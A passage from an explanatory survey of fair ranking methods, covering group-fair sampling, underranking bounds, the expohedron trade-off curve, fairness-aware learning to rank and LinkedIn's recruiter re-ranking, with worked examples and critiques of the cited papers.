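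|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | broken | average shortfall of 0.8 or more |
| Greedy method of Celis and colleagues | met | average shortfall of 0.8 or more |
| Linear program with individual minimums only | broken in nearly every list | met |
| Linear program with group limits on average | sometimes broken when strict | met |
| Blocks first | met | met |

The shortfall of the first two methods follows almost directly from the measure, which is the missing fraction of each minimum, averaged over all combinations of item and block. In the synthetic data, a fixed list fills 40 of the 200 combinations and gives the other 160 a probability of zero, so the average can't be below 0.8. A missing 1% chance also counts as much as a missing 50% chance. The fourth method is a more informative comparison because it had the same rules and failed only in how it produced single lists.

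The new method lost at most 6% of utility, although its guarantee allowed losses of 51% to 65%. The worst case occurs only when a few items hold nearly all the relevance and the method puts them in the same block, and these datasets had many useful items. The paper describes the 6% loss as relative to other methods under the same constraints in one place and relative to unconstrained sorting in another.

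### Sampling without comparing groups

The block method relies on relevance scores, or at least on knowing how large their errors are. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* uses only the order within each group, because bias may distort comparisons between groups. It imposes three requirements:

- Members of the same group always appear in their given order.
- Every permitted combination of group sizes is equally likely, and no other combination ever occurs.
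- For given group sizes and a given start of the list, two groups are equally likely to take the next two places in either order.

Only one probability distribution satisfies all three. To draw from it, a site picks the group sizes at random, shuffles the places among the groups, and then fills each group's places in order.

If a group must hold between L and U of the k places, each place goes to that group with a probability between L/k and U/k. The group's average share of exposure therefore stays within the same limits, whatever the position weights. For the six applicants, with three places per group, the method gives men and women equal exposure and loses 0.47% of utility. This is close to the smallest possible loss under equal exposure, 0.43%, even though the method never compares men's scores with women's. If the women's relevance were near zero, however, the loss would be about 21%,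 and the method could not detect this.

Every list meets the limits for the top k as a whole, but shorter prefixes are balanced only on average. With five men and five women in ten places, one list in six starts with three people of the same gender. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis also offer a version that fills the list block by block to meet limits on chosen prefixes, but they don't prove that it samples from a distribution with the same properties.

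They tested their methods on German credit scores and on results from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Adults under 25 made up 15% of the credit data but only 10% of the 100 highest scorers. Over 1,000 draws, the protected groups' average representation met the limits throughout the top 100. The researchers report little loss of NDCG but do not prove a bound on the loss. They also warn that randomised rankings can be risky and opaque in high-stakes decisions that happen only once. An applicant for a single job may rank low just because of the draw.

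### Limiting how far anyone falls

In *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) protect individuals without randomisation. They start from a merit ranking that they assume is correct, and limit how far the fair ranking can move anyone down. A ranking has an underranking of γ if nobody's new rank is more than γ times their original rank. With γ = 2, the tenth-best candidate can fall no lower than twentieth.

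High utility doesn't ensure low underranking. Moving the best of the six applicants from first place to last, and everyone else up by one, lowers utility by only 0.45% but produces an underranking of 6.

Group limits make some underranking unavoidable. Suppose the 100 best candidates are men, and men may hold at most half of each block of ten. These men need at least 20 blocks, so the last of them can be placed 195th at best. In general, if a group may hold at most a share s of each block, γ must be at least 1/s in the worst case for long lists. A minimum for the other groups has the same effect, because it limits the places left for this one.

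The algorithm achieves this lower bound for blocks. It first spreads out the original ranking so that each block receives only as many people as the strictest limit allows for one group. It then fills the gaps with people from further down while respecting the limits. Nobody falls further than in the first step, because later moves only go upwards. The proof requires the groups' maximum shares to add up to more than 100% and their minimum shares to add up to less than 100%. It therefore covers a range of 40% to 60% for each of two groups, but not a requirement of exactly 50% each.

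For that range, γ is 1/0.6, or 1.67. This also implies a bound on utility, although the paper doesn't derive one. With logarithmic weights, the third-best person can lose the largest share of exposure, falling to fifth place and keeping 77% of it. Everyone else keeps at least that share, so the ranking has at least 77% of the sorted list's utility. For blocks of ten, this is a stronger guarantee than the randomised method's 0.45, and it is relative to the unconstrained optimum. But the paper's method covers only group limits and gives no one a random chance at a higher place.

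In tests on the German credit data and on risk scores for criminal defendants, stricter minimums for under-represented groups generally increased underranking. On the defendants' data, with race as the protected attribute, the exact method of Celis and colleagues had almost the same NDCG and group balance as the new algorithm but much worse underranking. The new algorithm ranked 1,000 people in 1.8 seconds, compared with 301 seconds for the exact method.

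In practice, a trustworthy ranking by merit may not exist. When the same researchers later compared this algorithm with their random sampling, the algorithm had very high NDCG but placed few members of the protected groups near the top, because it followed scores that put most of them towards the bottom.

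## Computing the whole trade-off curve

Every method so far needs a decision in advance, such as a fairness rule, a cap on a group or, in the integer program for amortised fairness, a minimum NDCG. It then returns one ranking policy. A site's operators might prefer to see how much utility they would lose at each degree of fairness before choosing one. The policies worth considering are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy improves fairness or utility without worsening the other. Together they form a curve from the sorted list to the fairest policy.

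A site could find points on this curve by solving a separate optimisation problem for each balance between the two goals. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) computes the whole curve in one pass. Its method works directly with exposures instead of the placement matrix, so twenty items need 20 numbers instead of 400.

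### The shape of attainable exposures

An exposure vector lists the exposure of every item. The expohedron is the set of exposure vectors that randomised rankings can produce. Its corners are the exposure vectors of single orderings, and mixtures of orderings give the other points.

With three items A, B and C, and position weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5, each ordering is a point whose coordinates are the exposures of A, B and C. The order ABC gives (1, 0.631, 0.5) and CBA gives (0.5, 0.631, 1). The coordinates always add up to 2.131, so all six points lie in one plane, where they form a hexagon with alternating long (0.52) and short (0.19) sides, like a triangle with its tips cut off. Each short side joins two orderings with the same item on top, and each long side joins two with the same item at the bottom. At the centre of the hexagon, every item has an exposure of 0.710.

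Before looking for a policy that meets an exposure target, a site can check whether the target lies inside this shape. The majorisation test has two parts:

- The targets of all the items add up to the total position weight.
- For every k, the k largest targets add up to no more than the first k position weights.

The second part is necessary because no ranking can give k items more than the k best places. A classical theorem shows that the two parts together are sufficient. The same condition determined whether Biega and colleagues' method could reach perfect balance when one query repeats.

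The table applies the test to two merit-proportional targets. The first uses relevance scores of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, from an illustration by Kletti and colleagues, and the second uses 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30.

| Sum of targets | Limit | Similar scores | Dissimilar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.947 |
| Two largest | 1.631 | 1.480 | 1.776 |
| All three | 2.131 | 2.131 | 2.131 |

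The first target passes. The second fails because A and B together deserve more than the first two places provide, although no item deserves more than the top place provides. Equivalently, C deserves only 0.355, which is less than the 0.5 that the last place gives.

### Following the curve

Kletti and colleagues define unfairness as the straight-line distance between the exposure vector and the target. Unlike Biega and colleagues' measure, this distance squares each item's shortfall, so one large shortfall counts more than several small ones with the same total.

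The method starts at the fairest point, the target itself, and finishes at the sorted list. All exposure vectors with the same utility lie on a flat surface perpendicular to the vector of relevance scores. The point on that surface closest to the target is therefore straight ahead in the direction of the relevance scores. The steps are:

1. Start at the target and move in the direction of the relevance scores, after subtracting their average so that total exposure stays constant.
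2. Stop at the border of the expohedron, where one of the limits in the majorisation test becomes exact.
3. Continue along the border in the direction closest to the original one, until another limit becomes exact.
4. Repeat until the exposures are those of the sorted list.

Once a limit holds with equality, it stays that way for the rest of the route, so the route for n items has at most n − 1 straight segments.

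With the similar scores, the direction is (0.05, 0, −0.05), so the method first transfers exposure from C to A. It reaches the border when C's exposure falls to 0.5, where C is always last. From there it can only transfer exposure from B to A, and it continues until A is always first.

| Point on the curve | Exposures of A, B and C | Unfairness | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | 0.770, 0.710, 0.651 | 0 | 1.46% |
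| Where the route turns | 0.921, 0.710, 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.30% |
| Sorted list | 1.000, 0.631, 0.500 | 0.287 | 0 |

The utility lost per unit of unfairness removed rises from the bottom of the table to the top. A small reduction in unfairness near the sorted list loses about two thirds as much utility as the same reduction near the fairest point. The curve is also better than simply alternating between the sorted list and the fairest policy, though only slightly in this example. A site that used the fairest policy for 21% of searches and the sorted list for the rest would lose 0.30% of utility and have an unfairness of 0.227, while the policy on the curve with the same loss has an unfairness of 0.214.

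The method works for any attainable target that never gives a more relevant item less exposure than a less relevant one. The target can be equal exposure, for example, and need not be proportional to relevance.

### From a point to a schedule

A point on the curve is only a list of exposures, so the site still needs orderings that produce it. Kletti and colleagues find them by adapting a general geometric procedure. It starts at the corner for the ordering that puts the items with the highest exposures first, and draws a line from there through the chosen point to the opposite border. The chosen point is then a mixture of that corner and the border point. The border point lies on a face with fewer dimensions, and the procedure splits it in the same way until it reaches a corner.

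For the fairest point in the example, the line from ABC reaches the border where A is always last. The split gives ABC 53.9% of searches, CBA 24.6% and BCA 21.5%. Each item gets exactly its target on average, but the method doesn't limit how uneven a single list can be, and A, the most relevant item, is last in 46% of the lists.

The procedure needs at most n orderings, far fewer than a placement matrix can require. Its running time grows roughly as n² log n, so doubling the length of the list slightly more than quadruples it.

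Kletti and colleagues also replace random draws with a fixed schedule. Each ordering has a counter that starts at zero. The site shows the ordering with the lowest counter and then adds 1 divided by that ordering's intended share, so rarer orderings wait longer for their next turn. In the example, the first ten searches would get

ABC, CBA, BCA, ABC, ABC, CBA, BCA, ABC, ABC, CBA.

The counts of 5, 3 and 2 are as close to the intended 5.4, 2.5 and 2.1 as whole numbers allow. Such a schedule can stay closer to the intended shares when it has fewer orderings to fit in, which is another advantage of needing only n orderings.

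### Tests on two search datasets

Kletti and colleagues tested the method on 198 queries from the TREC 2020 Fairness Track, a shared benchmark for fair search, and 795 queries from MSLR, a web search dataset. They estimated the relevance probabilities for TREC themselves, and for MSLR they divided the dataset's 0 to 4 grades by 4. They used logarithmic position weights and kept only queries with fewer than 100 items, partly because the linear program would have taken too long on longer lists. Their own program also had numerical trouble with long lists, where some faces of the expohedron are smaller than the computer's rounding error.

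They compared it with four other methods:

- Singh and Joachims's linear program, which finds only the fairest point.
- A quadratic program, which finds one Pareto-optimal placement matrix for each balance between utility and fairness.
- A Plackett-Luce model, which fills the list from the top by random draws that favour relevant items. A setting controls how strongly it favours them.
- A controller, which adds a bonus to the score of any item that has had too little exposure and then sorts by the new scores.

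The table gives the average time per query in seconds, including the time to produce the stated number of rankings.

| Method | TREC, 1,000 rankings | TREC, 10,000 | MSLR, 1,000 | MSLR, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expohedron, whole curve | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Linear program, fairest point only | 2.39 | 2.75 | 31.35 | 31.74 |
| Controller, one setting | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Plackett-Luce, one setting | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

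Most of the time saved over the linear program comes from splitting the solution into orderings faster. On TREC, solving the linear program took 0.09 seconds, about as long as tracing the whole curve, but decomposing its placement matrix took 2.26 seconds, compared with 0.07 for the geometric split. On synthetic lists of 100 items, the matrix decomposition took 70 seconds. The quadratic program took 0.84 seconds on TREC and 15.2 on MSLR before any decomposition.

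Kletti and colleagues write that their method becomes faster than the controller after several thousand rankings. Their timings support this for TREC, where the two would take equal time at about 7,000 rankings. On MSLR, the controller was still twice as fast after 10,000 rankings and, at the same rates, would remain faster until about 23,000. But the controller has to start again for every setting, while the expohedron method computes all the points on the curve at once.

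The quadratic program and the expohedron found the same curve, as expected. Plackett-Luce was far from it except where NDCG was close to 1. The controller's results were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. It approached the target exposures faster than any other method, although it is not guaranteed to do so elsewhere. The fixed schedule approached them faster than random draws from the same mixture did.

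Kletti and colleagues plot the curves for both datasets on an NDCG scale from 0.94 to 1, which suggests an average loss of at most about 6% at the fair end, though the paper doesn't state the loss. They calculated NDCG with the same relevance scores that produced the rankings, so this estimate leaves out any loss from errors in the scores. Every curve built on a trained model has this problem.

### When merit asks for too much

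At the fair end of these curves, exposure is not always proportional to merit. When a proportional target fails the majorisation test, Kletti and colleagues mix it with equal exposure, using the smallest share of equal exposure that makes the result attainable. This amounts to adding the same constant to every item's merit. For the same problem, Singh and Joachims suggested adding items to the list.

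For the dissimilar scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, the necessary share is 41%. The target changes from 0.947, 0.829 and 0.355 to 0.851, 0.780 and 0.500, which is the target that scores of 1.21, 1.11 and 0.71 would give. A policy that meets the new target has zero unfairness by definition, yet it gives C 57% more exposure per unit of relevance than A.

The attainable point closest to the original target is 0.875, 0.756 and 0.500, not the adjusted target. The closest point also loses less utility, 0.90% compared with 1.07% for the adjusted target. Judged by the original idea of merit, the fairest policy on the adjusted curve is therefore slightly worse in both fairness and utility than the policy that reaches this point.

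Adjustments of this kind must have been common on MSLR if its lists often contained documents graded 0. Proportionality would give such documents no exposure, but with logarithmic weights even the last place gets some. In a list of 100, one document graded 0 raises the share of equal exposure to at least 72%, and fifty raise it to at least 77%, which gives those fifty more than three quarters of the average exposure.

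This also helps explain why NDCG stayed high. An adjusted target always lies on the border of the expohedron, where, for some k, the k most relevant items always fill the first k places. In the three-item example, C is always last, so the policy only varies the order of A and B.

### Curves for groups

*Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* extends the method from individuals to groups. A group target does not specify how members share their exposure, so the fairest policies form a region instead of a single point. The exact method starts at the fairest policy with the highest utility and compares the possible next directions at each turn. It found the correct curve on small synthetic lists, but the number of turns was unpredictable and the running time rose quickly.

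*Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* therefore adds an approximation that replaces the chain of straight segments with arcs on a sphere and corrects them at a few exactly calculated points. Every corner of the expohedron lies on this sphere because all orderings give the same exposures in a different arrangement, which puts the corners at the same distance from the centre. The paper reports that the coarsest version takes 0.28 seconds per query on TREC and 0.56 on MSLR, compared with 1.23 and 4.45 for twenty points from a quadratic program. On MSLR, one corrected point was enough to match the exact curve.

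The controller did much worse here than in the individual case. Its average results converged to a single point after 1,000 rankings, whatever its setting. On TREC that point had an NDCG of 0.995 and a normalised unfairness of 0.13, but on MSLR it had an NDCG of 0.94 and an unfairness of 0.93. The paper suggests that longer lists and many tied scores were the cause.

With only two groups, a simpler way to trace the curve is to add a bonus to the score of everyone in the group that falls short of its target, then re-sort the list as the bonus rises gradually from zero. Each time a member of that group overtakes a member of the other, the list takes a new order, and mixtures of successive orderings make up the curve. This works because, for any given division of exposure between the groups, the most useful policy sorts people by their scores after some bonus is added.

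### Readers who stop once satisfied

All these results assume that the attention a position gets doesn't depend on what is ranked above it. But someone who finds a good answer in first place may never look at the second. Naver's patent document *Fairness utility trade-off in ranking as a geometric projection problem* models such readers with a Dynamic Bayesian Network.

Each item is either relevant or irrelevant. After each item, the reader has the patience to continue with probability c. A relevant item also satisfies her with probability s, in which case she stops. An item at position k with m relevant items above it therefore has

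exposure = c^(k − 1) × (1 − s)^m.

Naver's example has one relevant and one irrelevant item, and its figures correspond to c = s = 1/2. Utility is the exposure of the relevant item.

| Policy | Exposure of relevant item | Exposure of irrelevant item | Total exposure | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant item always first | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.750 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 25% |
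| Relevant item first 40% of the time | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 | 30% |
| Irrelevant item always first | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 50% |

A uniformly random order no longer gives equal exposure, because the relevant item takes readers from the irrelevant one whenever it ranks first, and this loss affects only the irrelevant item. To equalise exposure, the site has to put the irrelevant item first 60% of the time, which reduces utility by 30%. If attention depended only on position, with weights of 1 and 0.5, putting each item first half the time would equalise exposure and reduce utility by 25%.

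Total exposure is no longer constant either. Naver proves that

total exposure = constant − cs/(1 − c) × utility,

so the more useful a ranking is, the less exposure there is to share, because satisfied readers leave. In the example the constant is 1.75 and the multiplier is 0.5.

The attainable exposures still form a flat shape with n − 1 dimensions, but it is tilted because a weighted total of the exposures now stays constant instead of the plain total. In the example, the weighted total counts the relevant item's exposure one and a half times. Any attainable point is still a mixture of at most n orderings. But the corners are no longer rearrangements of the same numbers, so the majorisation test doesn't apply in its earlier form.

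Some measures of fairness also stop working when total exposure varies. Minimising the sum of squared exposures produces equality when the total is constant, but otherwise lowering the total also reduces the sum. In Naver's example, the minimum is at an exposure of about 0.8 for the relevant item and 0.55 for the irrelevant one.

Naver splits the distance from the target into two parts. One part is the difference in average exposure, which measures lost utility, since exposure rises as utility falls. The other is how much individual items vary around that average, which measures unfairness. An administrator sets the relative importance of the two parts, and the system looks for the attainable point with the smallest combined distance. Changing the setting traces out a trade-off curve.

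Naver sets an item's merit-based target to its average exposure over all the orderings that put every relevant item above every irrelevant one, rather than making exposure proportional to merit. When the relevant items are known, meeting these targets doesn't reduce utility. With three relevant and two irrelevant items, for example, a site can rotate the relevant items through the top three places and the irrelevant ones through the bottom two. After six rankings, equally relevant items have had equal exposure and every ranking has had the highest possible utility, so the trade-off curve is a single point.

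The conflict returns when the site has only probabilities of relevance. Naver proves that the expected target is unattainable whenever at least two items have uncertain relevance. The target averages what would be fair in each possible case, but the site has to choose its rankings without knowing which case it is in. It can at best find the nearest attainable point, and the distance from that point to the target depends on how much weight the administrator gives to utility.

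## Training a ranking model to trade utility against exposure

Most of the methods so far take relevance scores as given and decide the order afterwards. In most search engines and recommenders, a model learns to score each item from its features, and the site sorts the items by score. Developers can also build fairness into the model's training, so that the scores already balance relevance against exposure and the site can still sort by score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* that this approach has the practical advantage of needing group labels only during training, whereas methods that reorder finished lists often need them for every list.

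### A penalty on a randomised ranker

Training improves a model through many small adjustments to its parameters. Sorting items by score makes this difficult, because a small change in one score usually leaves the order unchanged but sometimes abruptly swaps two items. A randomised ranker avoids these jumps because the probability it assigns to each ranking changes smoothly with the scores.

The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the list from the top. The probability that item i takes the next place is

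e^(h_i) / (sum of e^(h_j) over all items not yet placed),

where h_i is the item's score. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their chances of first place are 67%, 24% and 9%. Once the first item is on top, the second has a 73% chance of coming next, so the list appears in order of score 49% of the time.

Singh and colleagues train such a model to maximise

α × utility − (1 − α) × unfairness,

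where α lies between 0 and 1. The basic training method draws several rankings for each query, calculates this value for each, and adjusts the scores to make the better rankings more likely. Singh and Joachims had used a similar penalty in 2019, the year after they published their linear program.

A penalty discourages unfairness without capping it, so developers who want to keep the exposure gap below a certain figure have to train one model after another with different penalties. Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues tested two penalty methods in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) and found that a larger penalty didn't reliably produce a smaller gap. They also warn that if the penalty applies to the average over queries, a large gap favouring one group on some queries can cancel out a gap favouring the other group elsewhere.

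### An optimisation layer

Kotary and colleagues instead put the fairness constraint inside the model. Their system, SPOFR, first uses a neural network to predict the relevance of each item. A linear program then turns the predictions into a placement matrix P. It is essentially Singh and Joachims's program with a tolerance. If û is the column of predicted scores and w the column of logarithmic weights, it maximises

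û'Pw

on the condition that each group's average exposure differs from the average over all items by at most δ. Exposure has its own, steeper weights, 1/(1+j) for place j. In a list of 20, the average item then has an exposure of 0.132, so a δ of 0.01 lets a group's average be about 8% above or below the overall average.

The new part is the training. An ordinary model learns to predict relevance accurately, but SPOFR learns to make predictions that lead to good fair rankings. Let P*(x) be the program's solution for scores x, and let u be the true relevance. The loss is

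regret = u'P*(u)w − u'P*(û)w,

which is the utility that readers lose because the program had predictions instead of the truth. A prediction error that doesn't change the ranking has no effect on the regret.

The program's solution jumps as the scores change, so the regret has no useful gradient for training. SPOFR therefore trains on a smoother substitute for the regret. For each training query, it solves the program once with the true relevance scores u and once with 2û − u, which doubles the error in the model's predicted scores û. Training then lowers the scores of items that get more exposure in the second solution than in the first, and raises the scores of those that get less.

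Suppose two applicants have true relevance of 0.80 and 0.60, the model predicts 0.72 and 0.68, and no fairness rule applies. The predicted order is right, but doubling the errors would change the predictions to 0.64 and 0.76 and reverse the order. Training therefore pushes the predictions apart until their difference is at least half the true difference.

Because the program runs on every list the site shows, the limit on the exposure gap holds for every query, even if the predictions are poor. It holds on average over the draws, so a single list may exceed it. SPOFR can also enforce merit-proportional exposure, but that guarantee depends on the accuracy of the relevance figures used in the constraint.

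Kotary and colleagues compared SPOFR with the two penalty methods on lists of 20, using German credit data and the MSLR web search dataset. SPOFR had higher utility at similar levels of disparity, and it was the only method that kept every query within its limit. With looser limits, its DCG was very close to the maximum. The researchers suspect the tests were too easy, because the fairness constraints barely changed the best ranking. On MSLR, DCG fell as the number of groups rose from two to seven.

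SPOFR's main drawback is that it must also solve a linear program for each query, which takes longer as lists grow, while a penalised model only has to score the items.

### A proof that sorting by score falls short

SPOFR scores items one at a time but doesn't sort by those scores. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues prove that sorting by individual item scores cannot always reach the best trade-off, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of relevance and group membership. Utility is a sum of separate contributions from the items, but fairness depends on the rest of the list, which an item's individual score cannot reflect.

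Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' average expected clicks (relevance times position weight). In the counterexample, every item has a relevance of 1 and each group contains only one type of item. All rankings then have the same utility and can differ only in fairness.

Take a hiring site that shows three applicants at a time, each equally likely to be a man or a woman. All the men share one set of features, and all the women share another. A scoring model gives the same score to applicants with the same features, so it can only always put men first or always put women first.

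| Applicants | Men first | Women first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man, two women | 0.435 | 0.315 | 0.119 |
| Two men, one woman | 0.315 | 0.435 | 0.119 |

Putting the smaller group on top is always worse than putting the larger one there. The model can't adapt because it has no information about which group is smaller in a given list. Since both kinds of list occur, each of the two possible models puts the smaller group on top in some lists. Unfairness averages 0.281 for either model across all lists, with single-gender lists counted as fair. Putting the larger group first would reduce it to 0.237, and alternating the groups to 0.089.

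The proof requires that, in a list of length m, the weights of places j and m + 1 − j don't have the same sum for every j. Logarithmic weights meet this condition for lists of three or more. In a list of three, the first and last weights add up to 1.5, while twice the middle weight is 1.26. Weights that fall in equal steps, such as 3, 2 and 1, don't meet the condition, and it then makes no difference which group is on top. The proof therefore doesn't cover one of the paper's own examples, in which the items are sites awaiting inspection and the weights fall evenly.

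However, the condition is stricter than necessary. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, either scoring model has an unfairness of 1.5 on every mixed list, while alternating the groups gives an unfairness of zero. The proof does not cover alternating lists because it compares the scoring model only with lists that keep each group together.

For the same reason, the proof understates the gap between scoring models and the best trade-off. Singh and colleagues prove that, with nine items per list and logarithmic weights, every scoring model falls short by at least 0.05(1 − α), but the gap in their simulation was about six times larger, roughly 0.30(1 − α). A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. The scoring model's average unfairness is 0.296, putting the larger group first reduces it to 0.243, and the best mixed orders reduce it to about 0.002. For comparison, the average item on these lists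 has 0.473 expected clicks.

The gap shrinks when the two types differ in relevance. If the difference is large enough, putting the more relevant type first is best for the two goals combined, and a scoring model can produce that ranking.

A second theorem covers randomised scores, provided the model draws each item's score independently. Such a model will sometimes, by chance, rank everyone from the smaller group first. A ranker that put the larger group first in those cases and otherwise copied the model would be fairer. In the three-applicant example, a Plackett-Luce model with equal scores has an average unfairness of 0.217, which is better than a fixed score but much worse than alternating.

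### Trained scores against re-ranking

Singh and colleagues suggest learning relevance alone and reordering each list afterwards. They tested two fast ways of doing this:

- Greedy re-ranking sorts each group by relevance. At each place, it tries the best remaining member of each group and keeps the one that gives the better trade-off so far.
- Beam search works the same way but keeps several partial lists, four in the best version. A choice that looks poor at first can therefore still win.

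Both methods need everyone's group label when the site ranks them.

The synthetic test had five types of item with relevance from 1 to 5, alternating between two groups, and lists of eight drawn at random. It was small enough to find the best possible order for every list, and to find the best fixed scores by trying all 120 orders of the five types. The trained Plackett-Luce model matched the best fixed scores almost exactly, so its training had worked, but both fell clearly short of the best trade-offs. Greedy re-ranking did better than the trained model and came close to the optimum when α was above 0.5. At lower values of α, where fairness mattered more, it made short-sighted choices, and beam search came closer to the optimum.

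The second test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk scores from 1 to 10. Singh and colleagues treated the score for violent reoffending as relevance, ranked ten defendants at a time, and compared African-American with white defendants. The data only stand in for a real ranking problem, since a high place on such a list would hardly benefit a defendant. For α of 0.2 or more, the trained model did no better than either re-ranking method and usually did worse. Below 0.2, it achieved lower unfairness by giving up utility, while beam search kept utility high and unfairness low. Greedy re-ranking came close to beam search once α exceeded 0.5.

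The COMPAS comparison was not quite even. The re-ranking methods used relevance predictions from gradient boosting, which can learn more complex patterns than the linear model that produced the Plackett-Luce scores, although the paper describes the two as equally powerful. On film ratings, re-ranking performed about as well as the trained model when its predictions also came from a linear model, and better only with gradient boosting. On German credit data, however, re-ranking did better even with a simple logistic regression. The synthetic test is the clearest evidence because every method was given the true relevance.

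### Average exposure is a different standard

The theorems concern unfairness within each drawn list, so they don't cover methods that first average exposure over the draws, such as Singh and Joachims's linear program and SPOFR. In the three-applicant example, a Plackett-Luce model with equal scores gives men and women the same average exposure at no loss of utility. It is therefore optimal when fairness is judged by average exposure, although single lists are often unbalanced.

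When the fairness constraint applies to average exposure, scoring each item separately is enough, provided the system uses a better method than sorting by score. SPOFR feeds its network's relevance predictions into a linear program. If those predictions were perfect, the program would find the most useful ranking policy within the exposure limit.

Sorting can still fall short when fairness is averaged over different queries. Singh and colleagues tested this with the same five types of item, comparing every possible fixed scoring with a linear program that orders each list based on its contents.

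| Method | Utility | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful scoring | 13.36 | 0.45 |
| Most useful scoring with no unfairness | 11.75 | 0 |
| Linear program with no unfairness | 13.21 | 0 |

Removing the unfairness lowered utility by 12% with fixed scores but by only 1% with the linear program. These figures come from a single numerical example, which leaves out the option of switching between two scoring models with opposite biases. The published results also contain an error. For α of 0.8 and 0.9, the supposedly optimal solutions are slightly worse than scoring, although the program could have chosen the rankings that scoring produced.

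### Newer training methods

Research on training has continued despite this limit, partly because sorting by score is convenient. Oosterhuis and colleagues make it easier to train a Plackett-Luce model for any goal based on exposure. Their software samples some rankings to estimate each item's exposure. At each position, it counts every remaining item's chance of being chosen, not just the item drawn. Developers can write a fairness rule as a short formula in terms of exposure, and the software calculates how to adjust the scores.

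On two web search datasets, this method reduced unfairness about as well as an existing type of estimator that takes more work to program. The researchers trained for each fairness goal separately from utility, so their results don't show the cost in utility. Just before publication, they also found that their formula for adjusting the scores wrongly ignored the possibility that an item might not make the top ten. They published a correction but had no time to repeat the experiments.

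Zhang and colleagues focus on the top K places, since an employer may interview only the people at the top of a list. They minimise

ranking loss + C/2 × (average top-K exposure of group A − average top-K exposure of group B)²,

averaged over queries, where C sets the strength of the penalty. Items below place K count as having no exposure. To keep the formula smooth, the method replaces the sharp cut-off at place K with a gradual one.

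They tested the method on film recommendations, with 305 films per user divided into groups, for example horror films and all others. The table compares a penalty on the top K places with a penalty on the whole list. Both result columns count only the top K, and the changes are relative to training without a penalty.

| K | Penalty applies to | Loss of NDCG | Reduction in exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
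| 50 | top 50 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 50 | whole list | 0.5% | 26% |
| 100 | top 100 | 1.1% | 39% |
| 100 | whole list | 0.4% | 9% |
| 200 | top 200 | 1.2% | 65% |
| 200 | whole list | 0.3% | 65% |

The top-K penalty narrowed the gap more than the whole-list penalty did for the first 50 and 100 places. For the first 200, both penalties narrowed it equally, but the whole-list penalty reduced NDCG by about a quarter as much. All these losses are small compared with the reported standard deviations in NDCG, which are about 0.05, or roughly 8% of its value.

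The measure of exposure is also questionable. Zhang and colleagues define an item's exposure as e^(h_i) divided by the sum over all items, which is its chance of first place in a Plackett-Luce model. But their system sorts by score, so the attention an item gets depends on its position, not on the size of the score gap between it and the next item. Two items scored 2 and 0 get 88% and 12% of the measured exposure, while the same items scored 0.2 and 0 get 55% and 45%, although their order is the same. A model can therefore narrow the measured gap without changing the ranking. The drop in NDCG shows that some items did move.

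In *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the problem of choosing the penalty by setting a limit on the exposure gap and adjusting the penalty, known as a multiplier, during training. The multiplier rises while the gap is over the limit and falls once the gap is within it. Because each training step uses only a small batch of queries, the measured gap fluctuates, and the multiplier can accumulate this noise.

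Their method uses two numbers, a stored multiplier u and a current pressure

λ = u + ρ × (measured gap − limit), or 0 if this is negative,

where ρ sets how strongly the pressure reacts. The pressure λ acts as the penalty for the current step, while u moves only a fraction of the way towards it. If u is 2, ρ is 100 and the gap exceeds the limit by 0.01, the pressure is 3. With a fraction of one tenth, u rises only to 2.1, so one unusual batch has little lasting effect.

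In a ranking test, Liu and colleagues treated a gap of up to 0.015 as acceptable.

| Training method | NDCG@10 | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.394 | 0.0189 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.394 | 0.0171 |
| Multiplier that adds up the measured violations | 0.395 | 0.0183 |
| Multiplier replaced by the current pressure at each step | 0.400 | 0.0120 |
| Liu and colleagues' full method | 0.403 | 0.0115 |

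The full method reduced the gap by 39% while NDCG rose by 2%. A constraint can't raise the maximum utility a model could reach, so the increase must come from how training went, and it doesn't show that rankings can be made fairer without losing utility. A larger fixed penalty might also have met the limit.

Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this one calculates exposure from the scores with a smooth formula, not from the final positions. The limit applies to the average over queries, so unlike SPOFR, the method gives no guarantee for a single query. Liu and colleagues prove that a basic version of their method converges, but only for strongly convex problems with linear constraints, which excludes the neural network in their ranking test.

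## LinkedIn's recruiter search

The experiments described so far used stored data or simulations. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports a test of fair re-ranking on recruiters at work. LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search the site's members for candidates and message them. In 2018, LinkedIn tried reordering the results so that the top of each list had about the same proportions of men and women as all the candidates who matched the search.

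### Target shares and a greedy re-ranker

If 30% of the members who meet a recruiter's criteria are women, the target for that search is 30% women, whatever their share of the workforce. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equality of opportunity, because a qualified woman and a qualified man then have the same chance of appearing near the top. The rule counts everyone who meets the criteria as qualified, so it can't correct for criteria that exclude more women than men. LinkedIn infers members' gender, and errors in these guesses affect the targets and the rankings.

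If a group's target share is p, the first k places must include at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. With a target of 30% for women, the first five places must include one or two women and the first ten exactly three. These constraints are count caps with matching minimums, and they don't use position weights.

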